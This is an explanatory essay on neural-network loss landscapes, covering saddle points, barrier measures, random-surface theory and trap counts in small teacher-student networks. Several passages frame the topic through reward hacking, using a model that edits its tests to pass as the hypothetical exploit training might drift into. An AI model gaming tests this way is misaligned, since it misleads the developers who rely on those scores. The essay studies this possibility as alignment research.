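# Do high-dimensional neural loss landscapes contain barriers that stop gradient descent?

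## What a barrier is, and how an extra dimension can remove one

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the network do a task well. The loss measures how badly the network does with given values, usually by averaging its errors over a set of training examples. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the parameters. With two parameters, it would look like a hilly surface whose height is the loss, but real networks have far more. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits with 266,000 parameters and a larger image classifier with 14.7 million. Today's large language models have billions.

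In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the loss is the negative of the expected reward, so moving downhill increases the expected reward. A system can also earn reward through an exploit, which is behaviour that scores well on the training objective without doing what the designers intended. For example, a model rewarded when its program passes a set of tests might edit the tests. The intended behaviour and the exploit correspond to different regions of the same landscape, and the exploit's region may be lower.

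A barrier is a stretch of higher loss that stops training from moving to a better region. Some researchers argue that landscapes with millions or billions of dimensions have so many directions that there is almost always a way around. If these researchers are right, training can reach any better solution, including an exploit that lies beyond a stretch of worse performance. Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued both for and against such barriers.

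### Descent with one parameter

Gradient descent repeats a single rule:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the list of all the parameters and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and η is the step size, a small positive number. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so subtracting it moves the parameters downhill. Computing the gradient exactly requires a pass through all the training examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method in practice, estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. The estimates vary from batch to batch, and this noise sometimes makes an SGD step go uphill.

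A landscape with a single parameter x is enough to show how descent can fail:

f(x) = (x² − 1)² − 0.4x

The squared term makes two equally deep valleys, at x = −1 and x = 1, with a hill between them. The term −0.4x tilts the curve down towards the right. Suppose descent starts on the left, at x = −1.2, with a step size of 0.1. The slope there is about −2.51, so one step brings x to −0.949 and the next to −0.947. The steps keep shrinking, and x settles near −0.946, where the loss is about 0.39. The lowest point is near x = 1.047, where the loss is about −0.41. A negative loss is unusual in practice, but only differences in height matter here. The hill between the two points peaks at about 1.02, near x = −0.101.

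The slope of this curve, 4x³ − 4x − 0.4, is zero only at those three values of x. A point where the gradient is zero is a critical point, and plain gradient descent that lands on one stays there. The second derivative, 12x² − 4, gives the curvature, which is positive at the valley bottoms and negative at the hilltop. It is about 6.7 at the left-hand point, −3.9 at the top of the hill and 9.1 at the best point. The left-hand point is a spurious local minimum, or trap, because every small move from it raises the loss although lower loss exists elsewhere. With small steps, gradient descent reaches the trap from any start to the left of the hilltop and the best point from any start to the right. These two regions are the basins of the two minima.

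SGD might escape the trap where exact descent can't. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, notes that the variation between batches can knock the parameters out of a local minimum. Here the noise would have to carry them over a rise in loss of about 0.63, the difference between the hilltop and the trap.

### Measuring a barrier

For two parameter settings A and B, the loss barrier on the straight line between them is:

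max over t in [0, 1] of L((1 − t)A + tB), minus ½[L(A) + L(B)]

As t goes from 0 to 1, the mixture (1 − t)A + tB moves from A to B. The barrier height is the highest loss along this path minus the average loss of the two ends. Frankle and colleagues used this measure, with error rates instead of losses, to compare copies of a network that they had trained on data in different orders. They checked 30 evenly spaced mixtures and counted an increase of less than 2% as no barrier.

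In the one-parameter example, the barrier is 1.02 − (−0.01), or about 1.03. This is well above the 0.63 that x would have to climb from the trap, because the two ends differ in loss. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, and Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, both state the definition for ends of roughly equal loss. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) uses a variant that subtracts a weighted average of the end losses, with more weight on the nearer end. This gives 0.99 in the example, which is still more than the climb of 0.63. When one end is much lower than the other, it is more informative to measure how far a path rises above its starting point, if it rises at all.

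A barrier also belongs to a particular path, and another path between the same two points may not have one. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is the input itself, so that the loss is (ab − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) both have zero loss. Halfway along the straight line between them, at (50.5, 0.505), the product is about 25.5 and the loss is about 600. But the curve (s, 1/s), with s running from 1 to 100, joins the same two settings and has zero loss all the way. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a broad class of networks, the straight-line barrier between two zero-loss solutions can be arbitrarily high even when a path of zero loss connects them. The proof relies on very large weights, and limiting their size also limits the height of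 the barrier in this construction.

*Every* path from A to B has a barrier only if a wall of high-loss points completely separates them. On a line, a single point can be a wall, as the hilltop at x = −0.101 is. On a plane, the wall must be a curve without gaps, and in a space of a million dimensions it must be an unbroken surface of 999,999 dimensions. Much of the intuitive case against barriers rests on this requirement, although the geometry does not rule out such surfaces.

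### Adding a second parameter

Now give the example another parameter, y:

f(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)² − 0.4x

Along the line y = 0, the trap, hill and best point remain at the same heights. On the full plane, the two valleys are parts of one circular trench of radius about 1, and the hill is a peak in the middle that one can walk around.

With more than one parameter, curvature depends on direction. The eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, are the curvatures along a set of mutually perpendicular directions. A critical point is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, a local maximum if all are negative, and a saddle point if some are positive and some are negative. From a saddle point, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. At (−0.946, 0), the curvature is still about 6.7 in the x direction but about −0.42 in the y direction, so the former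 trap is now a saddle point. The landscape's only other critical points are the central peak and the best point, so no trap remains.

One can check the way down by hand. Keep the distance from the centre at 0.946 and move round the circle. The squared term stays constant while −0.4x falls steadily, so the loss drops from 0.39 on the left to −0.37 on the right. From there move outwards to x = 1.047, and it drops further to −0.41. The loss never rises. (The barrier formula, if one applied it to this path, would still return about 0.40, simply because the start is higher than the average of the two ends. This is why the condition of equal loss matters.)

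Gradient descent finds a similar route by itself unless it starts on the x-axis to the left of the peak, with y exactly zero. In that case the gradient has no y component, so the parameters stay on the axis until they reach the saddle. Any displacement from the axis, however small, lets them escape the saddle. With a step size of 0.1, each step near the saddle multiplies y by about 1.042. From y = 0.001, the parameters take roughly 260 steps to move round the circle to within 0.1 of the best point. Starting a thousand times closer to the axis adds about 170 steps.

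Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved that this exception is negligible in general. If the starting point is random and the step size is small enough, gradient descent has zero probability of converging to any given saddle with a direction of negative curvature, because the starting points that lead to such a saddle form a set of zero volume, like a line in a plane. The proof assumed a global limit on how fast the gradient can change, which a fourth-power function like the one here does not satisfy. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extended the result to functions without such a global limit, and to critical points that form continuous sets.

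These theorems describe where descent ends up but don't guarantee that it leaves a saddle quickly, and *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018), a survey, warns against inferring that it does. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, constructed reasonably natural functions and random starts for which plain descent needs exponentially many steps to get past the saddles. Small random perturbations reduced this to a polynomial number, which grows far more slowly. Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, showed that exponential delays can arise with only two parameters, on a function that is not pathological and with a fairly reasonable way of choosing the start. The randomness in SGD is therefore useful at saddles, apart from any help it gives in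 leaving traps.

It would be a mistake to conclude that an extra parameter always helps. Suppose y had entered the example differently:

f(x, y) = (x² − 1)² − 0.4x + y²

Gradient descent can still get stuck at (−0.946, 0), because the curvature in the y direction is now +2. Every path from left to right has to cross the line x = −0.101, where the loss is at least 1.02 everywhere, so the extra dimension provides no way around the barrier. An added dimension removes a barrier only if it provides a direction in which the loss falls, or at least a path that avoids the rise. We can't tell from the number of dimensions alone whether real networks have such a direction or path.

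*Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (2018) defines a stricter notion, the spurious valley, for cases where no detour exists. It takes all parameter settings whose loss is at or below some level c and divides them into connected pieces. A piece is a spurious valley if it does not contain a global minimum (a point with the lowest loss anywhere). If a landscape has no spurious valleys, then from every point some path leads to the lowest loss without going up. With c = 0.5, the one-parameter example splits into two pieces, and the left-hand one is a spurious valley. At the same level, the version with the circular trench forms a single ring.

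Enough extra parameters can guarantee the favourable case. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, proves that a network with one hidden layer has no spurious valleys if that layer has at least as many parameters as there are training examples and a global minimum exists. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) reports a similar theorem for deep networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, under some assumptions about the neurons' response. With a million training images, that layer would need at least a million neurons. A network can therefore be overparameterised, meaning that it has more parameters than it needs to fit its data, and still be far too narrow for this theorem to apply.

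### A path that nothing drives training along

Without the tilt, the loss in the circular example is (x² + y² − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the circle of radius 1. The endpoints (−1, 0) and (1, 0) have equal loss, so the barrier formula applies directly. The barrier is exactly 1 along the straight line between them, which passes over the central peak, and 0 along the circle.

Gradient descent will still not travel from one to the other. The gradient points directly towards or away from the centre, so small steps move the parameters in or out until they reach the circle, and never round it. A run that starts on the left therefore finishes on the left. It stays there because the loss has no slope along the circle. There is no barrier to cross, and the run is not trapped in the sense defined above, since no lower loss exists elsewhere. Noise could make the parameters wander round the circle,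 but the landscape is symmetrical, so they would have no preferred direction. Training followed the path earlier because the tilt of −0.4x gave it a slope.

Gradient descent can also be slow where nothing blocks it, because the slope may be very small. A region where the gradient is so weak that training barely moves is called a plateau. *Optimization and Deep Learning* illustrates this with the S-shaped function tanh(x), whose slope at x = 4 is about 0.0013. With a step size of 0.1, descent from there takes roughly 3,700 steps to reach x = 0, even though the function slopes downhill the whole way.

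Claims about barriers often conflate four questions: whether training gets trapped, whether a low-loss path to the other region exists, whether anything drives training along that path, and how long that takes. The answers below come from the examples and apply to exact gradient descent that has reached the left-hand point or come very near it.

| Landscape | Trapped? | Path without a rise? | Driven along it? | How long? |
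|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x² − 1)² − 0.4x | Yes | No | No | Never arrives |
| (x² − 1)² − 0.4x + y² | Yes | No | No | Never arrives |
| (x² + y² − 1)² − 0.4x | No, unless y is exactly 0 | Yes, downhill | Yes | About 260 steps from y = 0.001 |
| (x² + y² − 1)² | No, the loss is already lowest | Yes, flat | No | Never arrives |

An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (2014), an early experimental study, found that in most of the networks tested, the loss fell smoothly along the straight line from the starting parameters to the trained ones. SGD reached the same trained parameters by a different and more complicated route, so even when a clear downhill path exists, training may not follow it.

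The same distinctions apply if the left-hand point is the intended behaviour and the right-hand point is an exploit. In the landscapes with a trap, training that has reached the intended behaviour stays there, so the barrier acts as a safeguard. On the tilted circle, the same training drifts into the exploit, and because the loss improves at every stage, the drift could not be detected from the training curve alone. On the level circle, the exploit is reachable but scores no better, and which behaviour emerges depends on where training began. All of these outcomes are possible with two parameters. Which of them is typical with millions of parameters depends on how often critical points in those landscapes have a downhill direction.

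## Random surfaces: why saddle points should outnumber bad minima

A critical point can trap gradient descent only if the loss curves upwards in every direction, and a network with a million parameters has a million independent directions. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, the chance of all of them curving up would be 1 in 2 to the power of a million. Frye (2020), in *Finding Critical and Gradient-Flat Points of Deep Neural Network Loss Functions*, sketches a more general version of this argument. If the eigenvalues of the Hessian are drawn at random, and each has at least a small chance of being negative, then at least one will almost certainly be negative in a large enough network.

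The calculation behind this intuition comes from physics and works differently. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014). They argued that high-loss local minima are extremely rare in high dimensions and that saddle points are what slows training.

### Critical points of a random function

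*The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces* (Bray and Dean, 2006) studies Gaussian random fields, which are unrelated to neural networks. A Gaussian random field is a random function whose values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. The fields in the paper have an average value of zero, and the correlation between the values at two points depends only on the distance between them. Such a field is like a smooth, hilly landscape with no special places or directions, extended to N dimensions.

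They calculated how many critical points such a function has on average at each height and index. The index is the share of the Hessian's eigenvalues that are negative, so a minimum has index 0, a maximum has index 1 and a saddle point lies in between. In a large enough region, the number of critical points grows exponentially with N. But at any given height, nearly all of them have nearly the same index, and that index rises with the height. The spread of the index at a given height shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, or 1/N for some fields. Below a certain height almost all critical points are minima, and above a much greater height almost all are maxima.

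*Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields* (2025) describes the bottom of such landscapes in more detail. If the region is large enough, the lowest layer contains only minima. The next layer also contains saddles with one downhill direction, the one above it adds saddles with two, and so on.

The curve arises from the way the eigenvalues are distributed. For a large random symmetric matrix, a histogram of the eigenvalues has the shape of a semicircle centred on zero, so half of them are negative. Bray and Dean found the same semicircle at the critical points of their random functions, except that its centre moves with the height of the point. At low points it lies to the right of zero and most eigenvalues are positive. At high points it lies to the left. Their formula for the part of the semicircle below zero gives these values:

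| Centre of the semicircle, as a multiple of its radius | Share of negative eigenvalues | Downhill directions with a million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500,000 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 196,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.9% | 18,700 |
| 0.99 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 1 or more | 0% | 0 |

Even when the semicircle has moved 99% of the way, a landscape with a million dimensions still offers about 600 ways down.

Dauphin and colleagues concluded that a critical point whose loss is well above that of the global minimum is almost certainly a saddle, and that the probability of an exception falls exponentially with N. They also concluded that any local minimum is likely to have a loss very close to that of the global minimum.

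The claim about closeness to the global minimum goes beyond Bray and Dean's work, which did not compare typical minima with the lowest one. In their formulas, the height at which most minima lie does not depend on the size of the region, but the lowest point tends to be deeper in a larger region because there are more chances for an exceptionally deep minimum. The gap between a typical minimum and the lowest one therefore depends on the region's size. Bray and Dean also found that a small enough region almost surely contains no minima.

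### Why it is not a series of coin flips

The eigenvalues of a random matrix are not independent. Their joint probability contains the gap between every pair as a factor, so two eigenvalues are unlikely to lie close together. They behave as if they repelled one another, and making them all positive is unlikely because it squeezes them together.

In *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, Dean and Majumdar calculated the chance that this happens anyway. For a real symmetric matrix of size N, it falls roughly as exp(−0.2747 N²). With N = 10 that is about 1 in a trillion, whereas ten coins all land heads about once in a thousand tries. With N = 100 it is about 10⁻¹¹⁹³, against 10⁻³⁰ for the coins. *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* (Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2014), a forerunner of the paper by Dauphin and colleagues, gives an upper bound of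 order e^(−N), which is far larger than the actual chance.

Applied to the coin-flip argument, this wrongly predicts that a high-dimensional random function has no minima at any height. The number of critical points grows exponentially with N, but the probability that each is a minimum would shrink exponentially with N². Bray and Dean instead found exponentially many minima in a large enough region.

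This calculation doesn't apply to the Hessian at a critical point, because the curvatures in different directions share a component that depends on the height. Where a random function is unusually low, it tends to rise on all sides, so all the curvatures are larger together. The whole semicircle of eigenvalues can then shift to the right without changing shape. Requiring such a shift reduces the number of critical points by a factor exponential in N, but the total is also exponentially large, so some can remain. Changing the semicircle's shape would instead reduce the number by a factor exponential in N².

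The coin-flip model leaves out this link to height. If every direction had the same odds of curving upward at every height, minima would be just as rare near the bottom of the landscape as near the top, and we couldn't infer whether the minima that do exist are good or bad. The conclusion that *bad* minima are rare depends entirely on the shift with height.

### The test on small networks

Dauphin and colleagues then tested whether the loss of a real network has the same curve. They used small networks and reduced versions of the standard image collections MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object). They describe the networks as having a single layer in the main text, but report in the appendix that the CIFAR-10 points came from three-layer networks.

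Gradient descent moves away from saddle points, so it is no use for finding them. Newton's method approximates the loss near the current point by a quadratic function and jumps to where that function's gradient is zero, which draws it towards critical points of every kind. For MNIST, the researchers launched 200 searches, half from points passed during training, with a little noise added, and half from random parameters. For CIFAR-10, they trained 100 networks for 10 to 300 passes through the data and searched from where each one stopped.

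In both cases the points lay along a rising curve, with a larger share of negative eigenvalues at higher loss. The distribution of eigenvalues moved to the left as the loss increased, as the theory requires, but it was not a semicircle. It also had a large spike at zero, which indicates that the surface was almost flat in many directions.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the searches may not have found critical points. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, showed that Newton-type searches can stop at what they call gradient-flat points. These are places where the loss still slopes but the slope doesn't change along its own direction, so the curvature gives no clue about where the gradient would vanish. One of their examples, reduced to a single variable, is:

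f(x) = x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x + 40

The only critical point is at x = −3. At x = √2, the curvature is zero and the slope, about 3.3, is smaller than anywhere nearby. A search that minimizes the slope can settle there, but gradient descent continues downhill past it to x = −3.

To see how often this happens in networks, Frye and colleagues first tested their search on a linear network whose critical points were already known. The search recovered the correct relation between loss and index when they accepted only points with a squared gradient below 10⁻¹⁰. With a looser cut-off of 10⁻², the relation was badly wrong. They then ran 100 searches on a small non-linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Only 14% ended at likely critical points, while 28% ended in gradient-flat regions and 58% ended at neither.

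The points that were not critical still reproduced the rising curve that Dauphin and colleagues had reported, but the few likely critical points did not fit it. Those few had a low but non-zero index and the same loss as a network with all its parameters set to zero.

Dauphin and colleagues did not report the cut-off they used, so nobody can say how many of their points were critical. In one of their other plots, a related method stopped with a gradient only about ten times smaller than during training, which led Frye and colleagues to suspect that many of the points were gradient-flat. Their finding removes most of the experiment's support for the curve, though it does not refute it, because the same pattern appears whether or not the points are critical. The experiment still shows that, where the gradient is fairly small, more directions curve downwards at higher loss.

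### A link through spin glasses

Dauphin and colleagues had offered no mathematical reason why a network's loss should resemble a random function. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015) tried to supply one in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*. They considered networks whose neurons output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. The output of such a network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes the input value times the weights along the path, or nothing if a neuron on the path outputs zero. Under certain assumptions, the loss has the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physics model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. Mathematicians had already worked out how the critical points of that energy are arranged.

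The derivation relies on strong assumptions. It treats the input on every path as an independent random number, but in a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and one output, each pixel lies on 500 paths, so the model replaces its one value with 500 unrelated ones. It also assumes that each path is on or off at random, regardless of the input, whereas in a real network the input determines which neurons are active. It further assumes that a small set of distinct weights, spread evenly over the network, can stand in for the full set, and that the sum of the squared weights is fixed. Choromanska and colleagues themselves called some of these assumptions possibly unrealistic.

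In a large spin glass, the critical points with few downhill directions all lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum, and the critical points above that band are saddles with many downhill directions. To compare this with real networks, the researchers trained 1,000 networks on shrunken digit images, with hidden layers of 25 to 500 neurons. The rescaled final losses varied less from run to run in larger networks, much as they did in simulated spin glasses. For networks with 25 hidden neurons, the researchers also checked that every run ended at a minimum or at a saddle where no more than around 1% of the eigenvalues were negative. Training therefore did reach low-index points of similar quality, but this is only modest support for the spin-glass model, because other explanations also predict more uniform results in larger networks.

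People who cite the spin-glass model as evidence against barriers seldom mention that its high-dimensional landscape is full of them. Inside the low band, minima vastly outnumber saddles. Getting from one of these minima to the global minimum requires a climb that grows at least in proportion to the size of the model. The loss grows with the model's size too, so the climb stays large in relative terms. Choromanska and colleagues concluded that the search for the global minimum would take exponentially long. They did not regard this as a practical problem, because these barriers separate minima that are almost equally good, and the lowest one often fits the training data too closely to do well on new examples.

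### How long a saddle delays descent

If high-loss critical points are nearly all saddles, it matters whether gradient descent can escape them. Lee and colleagues proved that descent from almost every start does not converge to a saddle, but their theorem covers only strict saddles, which have at least one direction of negative curvature. The function x³ shows why strictness matters. It has zero slope and zero curvature at x = 0, with lower values to the left. Descent from x = 0.1 with a step size of 0.1 creeps towards zero, reaching about 0.003 after a thousand steps, and never crosses to the other side. The same happens from every nearby start on the right, so the chance of getting stuck is not zero. Frye and colleagues found many flat directions at points with a very small gradient, and took this as a sign that some saddles in real networks may not be strict.

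For a strict saddle, one can calculate the delay. Suppose that the curvature in the downhill direction is −c and the step size is η. Each step multiplies the displacement in that direction by 1 + ηc. If the displacement starts at 10⁻⁶ and the curvature stays the same until it reaches 1, the number of steps is:

ln(10⁶) / ln(1 + ηc)

With η = 0.1, this is about 13,800 steps for a curvature of −0.01 and about 13.8 million for a curvature of −0.00001. The starting displacement matters much less. Making the curvature ten times weaker multiplies the delay by ten, while starting ten times closer to the saddle adds only about 2,300 steps when the curvature is −0.01.

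When a saddle has many downhill directions, the steepest one determines how quickly gradient descent leaves. In Bray and Dean's semicircle, the eigenvalues range from the centre minus the radius to the centre plus the radius. Pascanu and colleagues note that descent may diverge if the step size exceeds 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. With a step size at that limit and the same starting displacement of 10⁻⁶, leaving a saddle takes about 20 steps when the semicircle is centred on zero, about 270 when the centre is at 0.9 of the radius, and about 2,800 at 0.99. On a random surface, then, saddles seriously delay descent only if they lie just above the level where minima start to outnumber them.

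Real networks are less favourable. According to Frye, their Hessians typically have many zero eigenvalues, some very large positive ones, and fewer, smaller negative ones. If the largest eigenvalue were 10,000 times the size of the most negative one, the same calculation would give about 138,000 steps.

Delays can also compound. While the parameters are near one saddle, upward curvature in another direction can shrink the displacement they need to escape the next. This causes the exponential delays in Du and colleagues' functions. If each delay is twice as long as the one before, the thirtieth is about 500 million times as long as the first. Noise prevents this compounding by keeping the displacement from shrinking toward zero. It helps less at a single saddle. In the example with a curvature of −0.01, if noise kept the displacement at 10⁻³, escape would still take about 6,900 steps.

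Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether saddles slow training in practice. Dauphin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with seven hidden layers by SGD until progress stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. They then switched to their own method, which divides the slope in each direction by the size of the curvature there. This speeds up movement along gently curved directions, including those that curve downward. The error fell to 0.57, compared with a previous best of 0.69.

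This shows that the stall was not at an inescapable minimum, but it does not prove that a saddle caused it, because the method would also help in a long, gently sloping valley with no saddle nearby. An experiment on a network that predicts text one character at a time gives more direct evidence about saddles. After SGD stalled on that network, the new method again made progress, while a more conventional method that suppresses negative curvature made little.

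*Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* reached a different conclusion. It tested seven kinds of model that performed well on standard benchmarks, and some of them had obstacles on the straight line from the starting parameters to the trained ones. A network for classifying photographs had a wide but low rise near the start. A generative model of digit images had what looked like a second minimum with a high loss, though SGD passed well to one side of it. In another network, trained to resist deliberately misleading images, a small, steep ridge confined SGD to a narrow canyon. The study nevertheless found no evidence that local minima or saddle points had slowed SGD in any of the models. SGD left the saddle near the origin, where training usually begins, without apparent difficulty, and in a digit classifier it spent most of its time in the flat bottom of a valley.

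The study suggested noisy gradient estimates and poor conditioning as more ordinary causes of slow training. Conditioning is poor when curvature differs so much between directions that a step size small enough for the most sharply curved direction is far too small for the least curved one.

These results have limits too. Researchers had already tuned the models until they trained well, so a model that got stuck was unlikely to be included. The straight line was also chosen to end at a solution SGD had found, so the lack of barriers along it does not show that there are none on the way to solutions SGD did not find.

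### Typical critical points and one chosen pair

The random-surface argument makes it plausible that a large network will not get stuck at a high loss, and experience with training large networks mostly supports this. The argument supports much more weakly the claim that training can reach *any* better solution.

Fixed training data and a layered design determine a network's loss and give it a structure that a random Gaussian field lacks. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the loss unchanged, so every solution has many exact copies elsewhere in the landscape. The Hessian of the loss also has many zero eigenvalues, while a random matrix of the kind that produces the semicircle distribution almost surely has none. Frye describes a later model that adds a second type of random matrix to correct for this, but also describes proofs that bad local minima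 exist in broad classes of networks, regardless of width.

Even on a random surface, bad minima can be an exponentially small share of critical points and still be numerous. If a landscape had 10¹⁰⁰⁰ critical points and only one in 10¹⁰⁰ were a bad minimum, it would still contain 10⁹⁰⁰ bad minima. Whether training reaches one depends on where it starts and the path it takes. Bray and Dean's calculation counts all critical points equally, and they warned that a search starting from specially prepared positions could find an unrepresentative sample. Training starts from such positions, so the critical points it finds may be unrepresentative too.

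The argument is least informative about a particular pair of solutions, such as an intended behaviour and an exploit. Suppose a model honestly solves 95% of its programming tasks, and editing the tests would bring its score to 100%. Both behaviours score well, so both lie near the bottom of the landscape, where a random surface has mostly minima and few saddles. In the spin-glass model, the climb from one low minimum to the lowest is also large. If a real network's landscape resembled these models, the honest behaviour could well be a trap, and the barrier would keep gradient descent from reaching the exploit. If it doesn't resemble them, the random-surface argument gives no guidance either way. Finding out whether a given network has traps requires examining its own loss function, which is feasible when the network has only a handful of neurons.

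## Small networks whose traps can be counted, and what extra neurons do to them

In a network with only a few neurons, researchers can find the traps and measure how often training ends in one. They mostly do this in a teacher-student setting, where a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network with fixed weights. A student with at least as many neurons as the teacher can copy it exactly, so the lowest possible loss is zero and any minimum with a higher loss is a trap.

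In the simplest version, the teacher has one hidden layer of M neurons and the student has one of K. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The student's output is the total over all its neurons:

ReLU(w₁·x) + ReLU(w₂·x) + … + ReLU(w_K·x)

Here x is the input and w₁ to w_K are the neurons' weight vectors. The entries of x are independent and normally distributed. The loss is half the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, averaged over all possible inputs, so it doesn't depend on a particular training set. The student is overparameterised if K is greater than M.

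### From one proven trap to families of traps

Safran and Shamir proved in 2018 that these landscapes can have traps when K = M, even if the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular to one another. Their proof was computer-assisted. In such proofs, a computer finds a point where training has almost stopped, and error bounds then show that an exact minimum with loss above zero lies nearby. In their experiments, wider students got stuck less often.

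Safran, Yehudai and Shamir gave a partial explanation in 2021. Suppose a student is stuck at a local minimum, and we replace one of its neurons, with weight vector w, by two neurons with weight vector w/2. The output stays the same, because ReLU(z/2) + ReLU(z/2) = ReLU(z). But the two halves can move apart, to w/2 + u and w/2 − u. Their combined output changes only for inputs that make one half positive and the other negative, and for those inputs it increases. If the student's output there was too low on average, moving the halves apart reduces the loss, so the minimum has become a saddle point. They proved that adding a neuron turns certain minima into saddle points, but did not settle what happens to the rest.

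Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) went on to classify the traps in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*. Because the inputs are normally distributed, the loss depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. For 17 student and 17 teacher neurons with 784 inputs, this replaces 13,328 adjustable weights with 442 numbers, which let them simulate training from 10,000 random starts by tracking only those numbers.

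The runs stopped at a few distinct levels of loss. At each level, a specific number of student neurons pointed roughly opposite to the teacher neurons they should have copied. Huang and colleagues therefore assumed that the reversed neurons were interchangeable with one another, as were the correctly aligned ones. This reduced the conditions for a critical point to 11 equations in 11 unknowns. The losses of the solutions with one, two, three and more reversed neurons closely matched the levels in the simulations.

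This is not a proven list of every trap. Others could exist that lack the assumed symmetry and that random starts seldom reach.

### Why a reversed neuron stays reversed

A reversed neuron would not stay that way on its own. In a student with a single neuron, gradient descent with small steps shrinks it and turns it round, unless it starts out exactly reversed. In a larger student the other neurons hold it in place. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, use an identity that helps to show how:

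ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2

The first term is the same for z and −z. A neuron that points exactly opposite to its teacher therefore gets this term right for every input, and only the linear term z/2 has the wrong sign. The linear terms of all the neurons add up, and their contribution to the loss is one eighth of the squared length of

(sum of the student's weight vectors) − (sum of the teacher's weight vectors)

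Suppose the teacher's vectors have length 1, one student neuron is the reverse of its teacher vector v, and the other student neurons match theirs exactly. The two sums then differ by 2v, so the loss is 4/8, or 0.5.

The other neurons can reduce this error together. With 17 neurons, each of the 16 aligned ones can tilt towards v by adding about 0.12v to its vector, which supplies 1.9v of the missing 2v in total. Each neuron moves only slightly, so its |z|/2 term is still nearly right, and the total loss drops to about 0.03. Smaller adjustments throughout the network lower it further. Huang's (2026) master's thesis, *Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, shows a loss of about 0.0125 for this kind of trap.

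The linear error that pulled the reversed neuron back towards the correct side has now almost disappeared. The aligned neurons offset the reversed ones until the gradient is zero and the reversed neurons can no longer flip, which Huang and colleagues call compensation. The required compensation becomes unstable when too many neurons are reversed, and this limits how many a trap can contain.

The explanation also fits what they saw with an S-shaped activation function in place of ReLU. Such a function changes sign when its input does, so a reversed neuron's output always has the wrong sign. In a small number of runs they still found local minima, but none with reversed neurons.

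### One extra neuron, then two

Huang and colleagues kept the teacher at 17 neurons and gave the student 17, 18 or 19. The table shows where training ended from the 10,000 starting points. The second column gives a count that follows from symmetry. When K = 17, reordering the student's neurons gives about 356 trillion equivalent copies of the perfect solution. For each copy, there are 17 ways to reverse one neuron, 136 ways to reverse two, and so on.

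| Reversed neurons | Traps per perfect solution, K = 17 | Starts ending there, K = 17 | K = 18 | K = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect solution) | – | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 17 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 136 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 680 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 2,380 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

The columns for 17 and 18 neurons add up to less than 100% because some runs ended with five or more reversed neurons or had not settled.

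Without a spare neuron, training usually fails, but much less often than the number of traps would suggest. Traps with four reversed neurons outnumber perfect solutions by 2,380 to 1, yet fewer starts end in them, so the average basin of such a trap is about 4,000 times smaller than a perfect solution's. This illustrates the caution in Bray and Dean's work on random surfaces that a count of critical points does not show where a search will end.

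Adding one spare neuron eliminates the trap in which one neuron is reversed. Huang and colleagues found no such stable solution in their equations, and no run ended there. They also took traps of the 17-neuron student, added an inactive neuron, and disturbed the weights slightly. The 17-neuron student returned to its trap, while the wider students moved away, as the 2021 result predicts.

Traps with two or more reversed neurons survive in a different form, in which the additional neuron carries weight and takes part in the compensation. In the solutions that Huang and colleagues calculated, it has the same overlap with every teacher neuron whose copy is reversed. A plausible explanation is that an additional neuron can replace one reversed copy, but when there are two it settles between the two teacher neurons and matches neither well. Slightly more starts ended with four reversed neurons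 when the network had 18 neurons than when it had 17.

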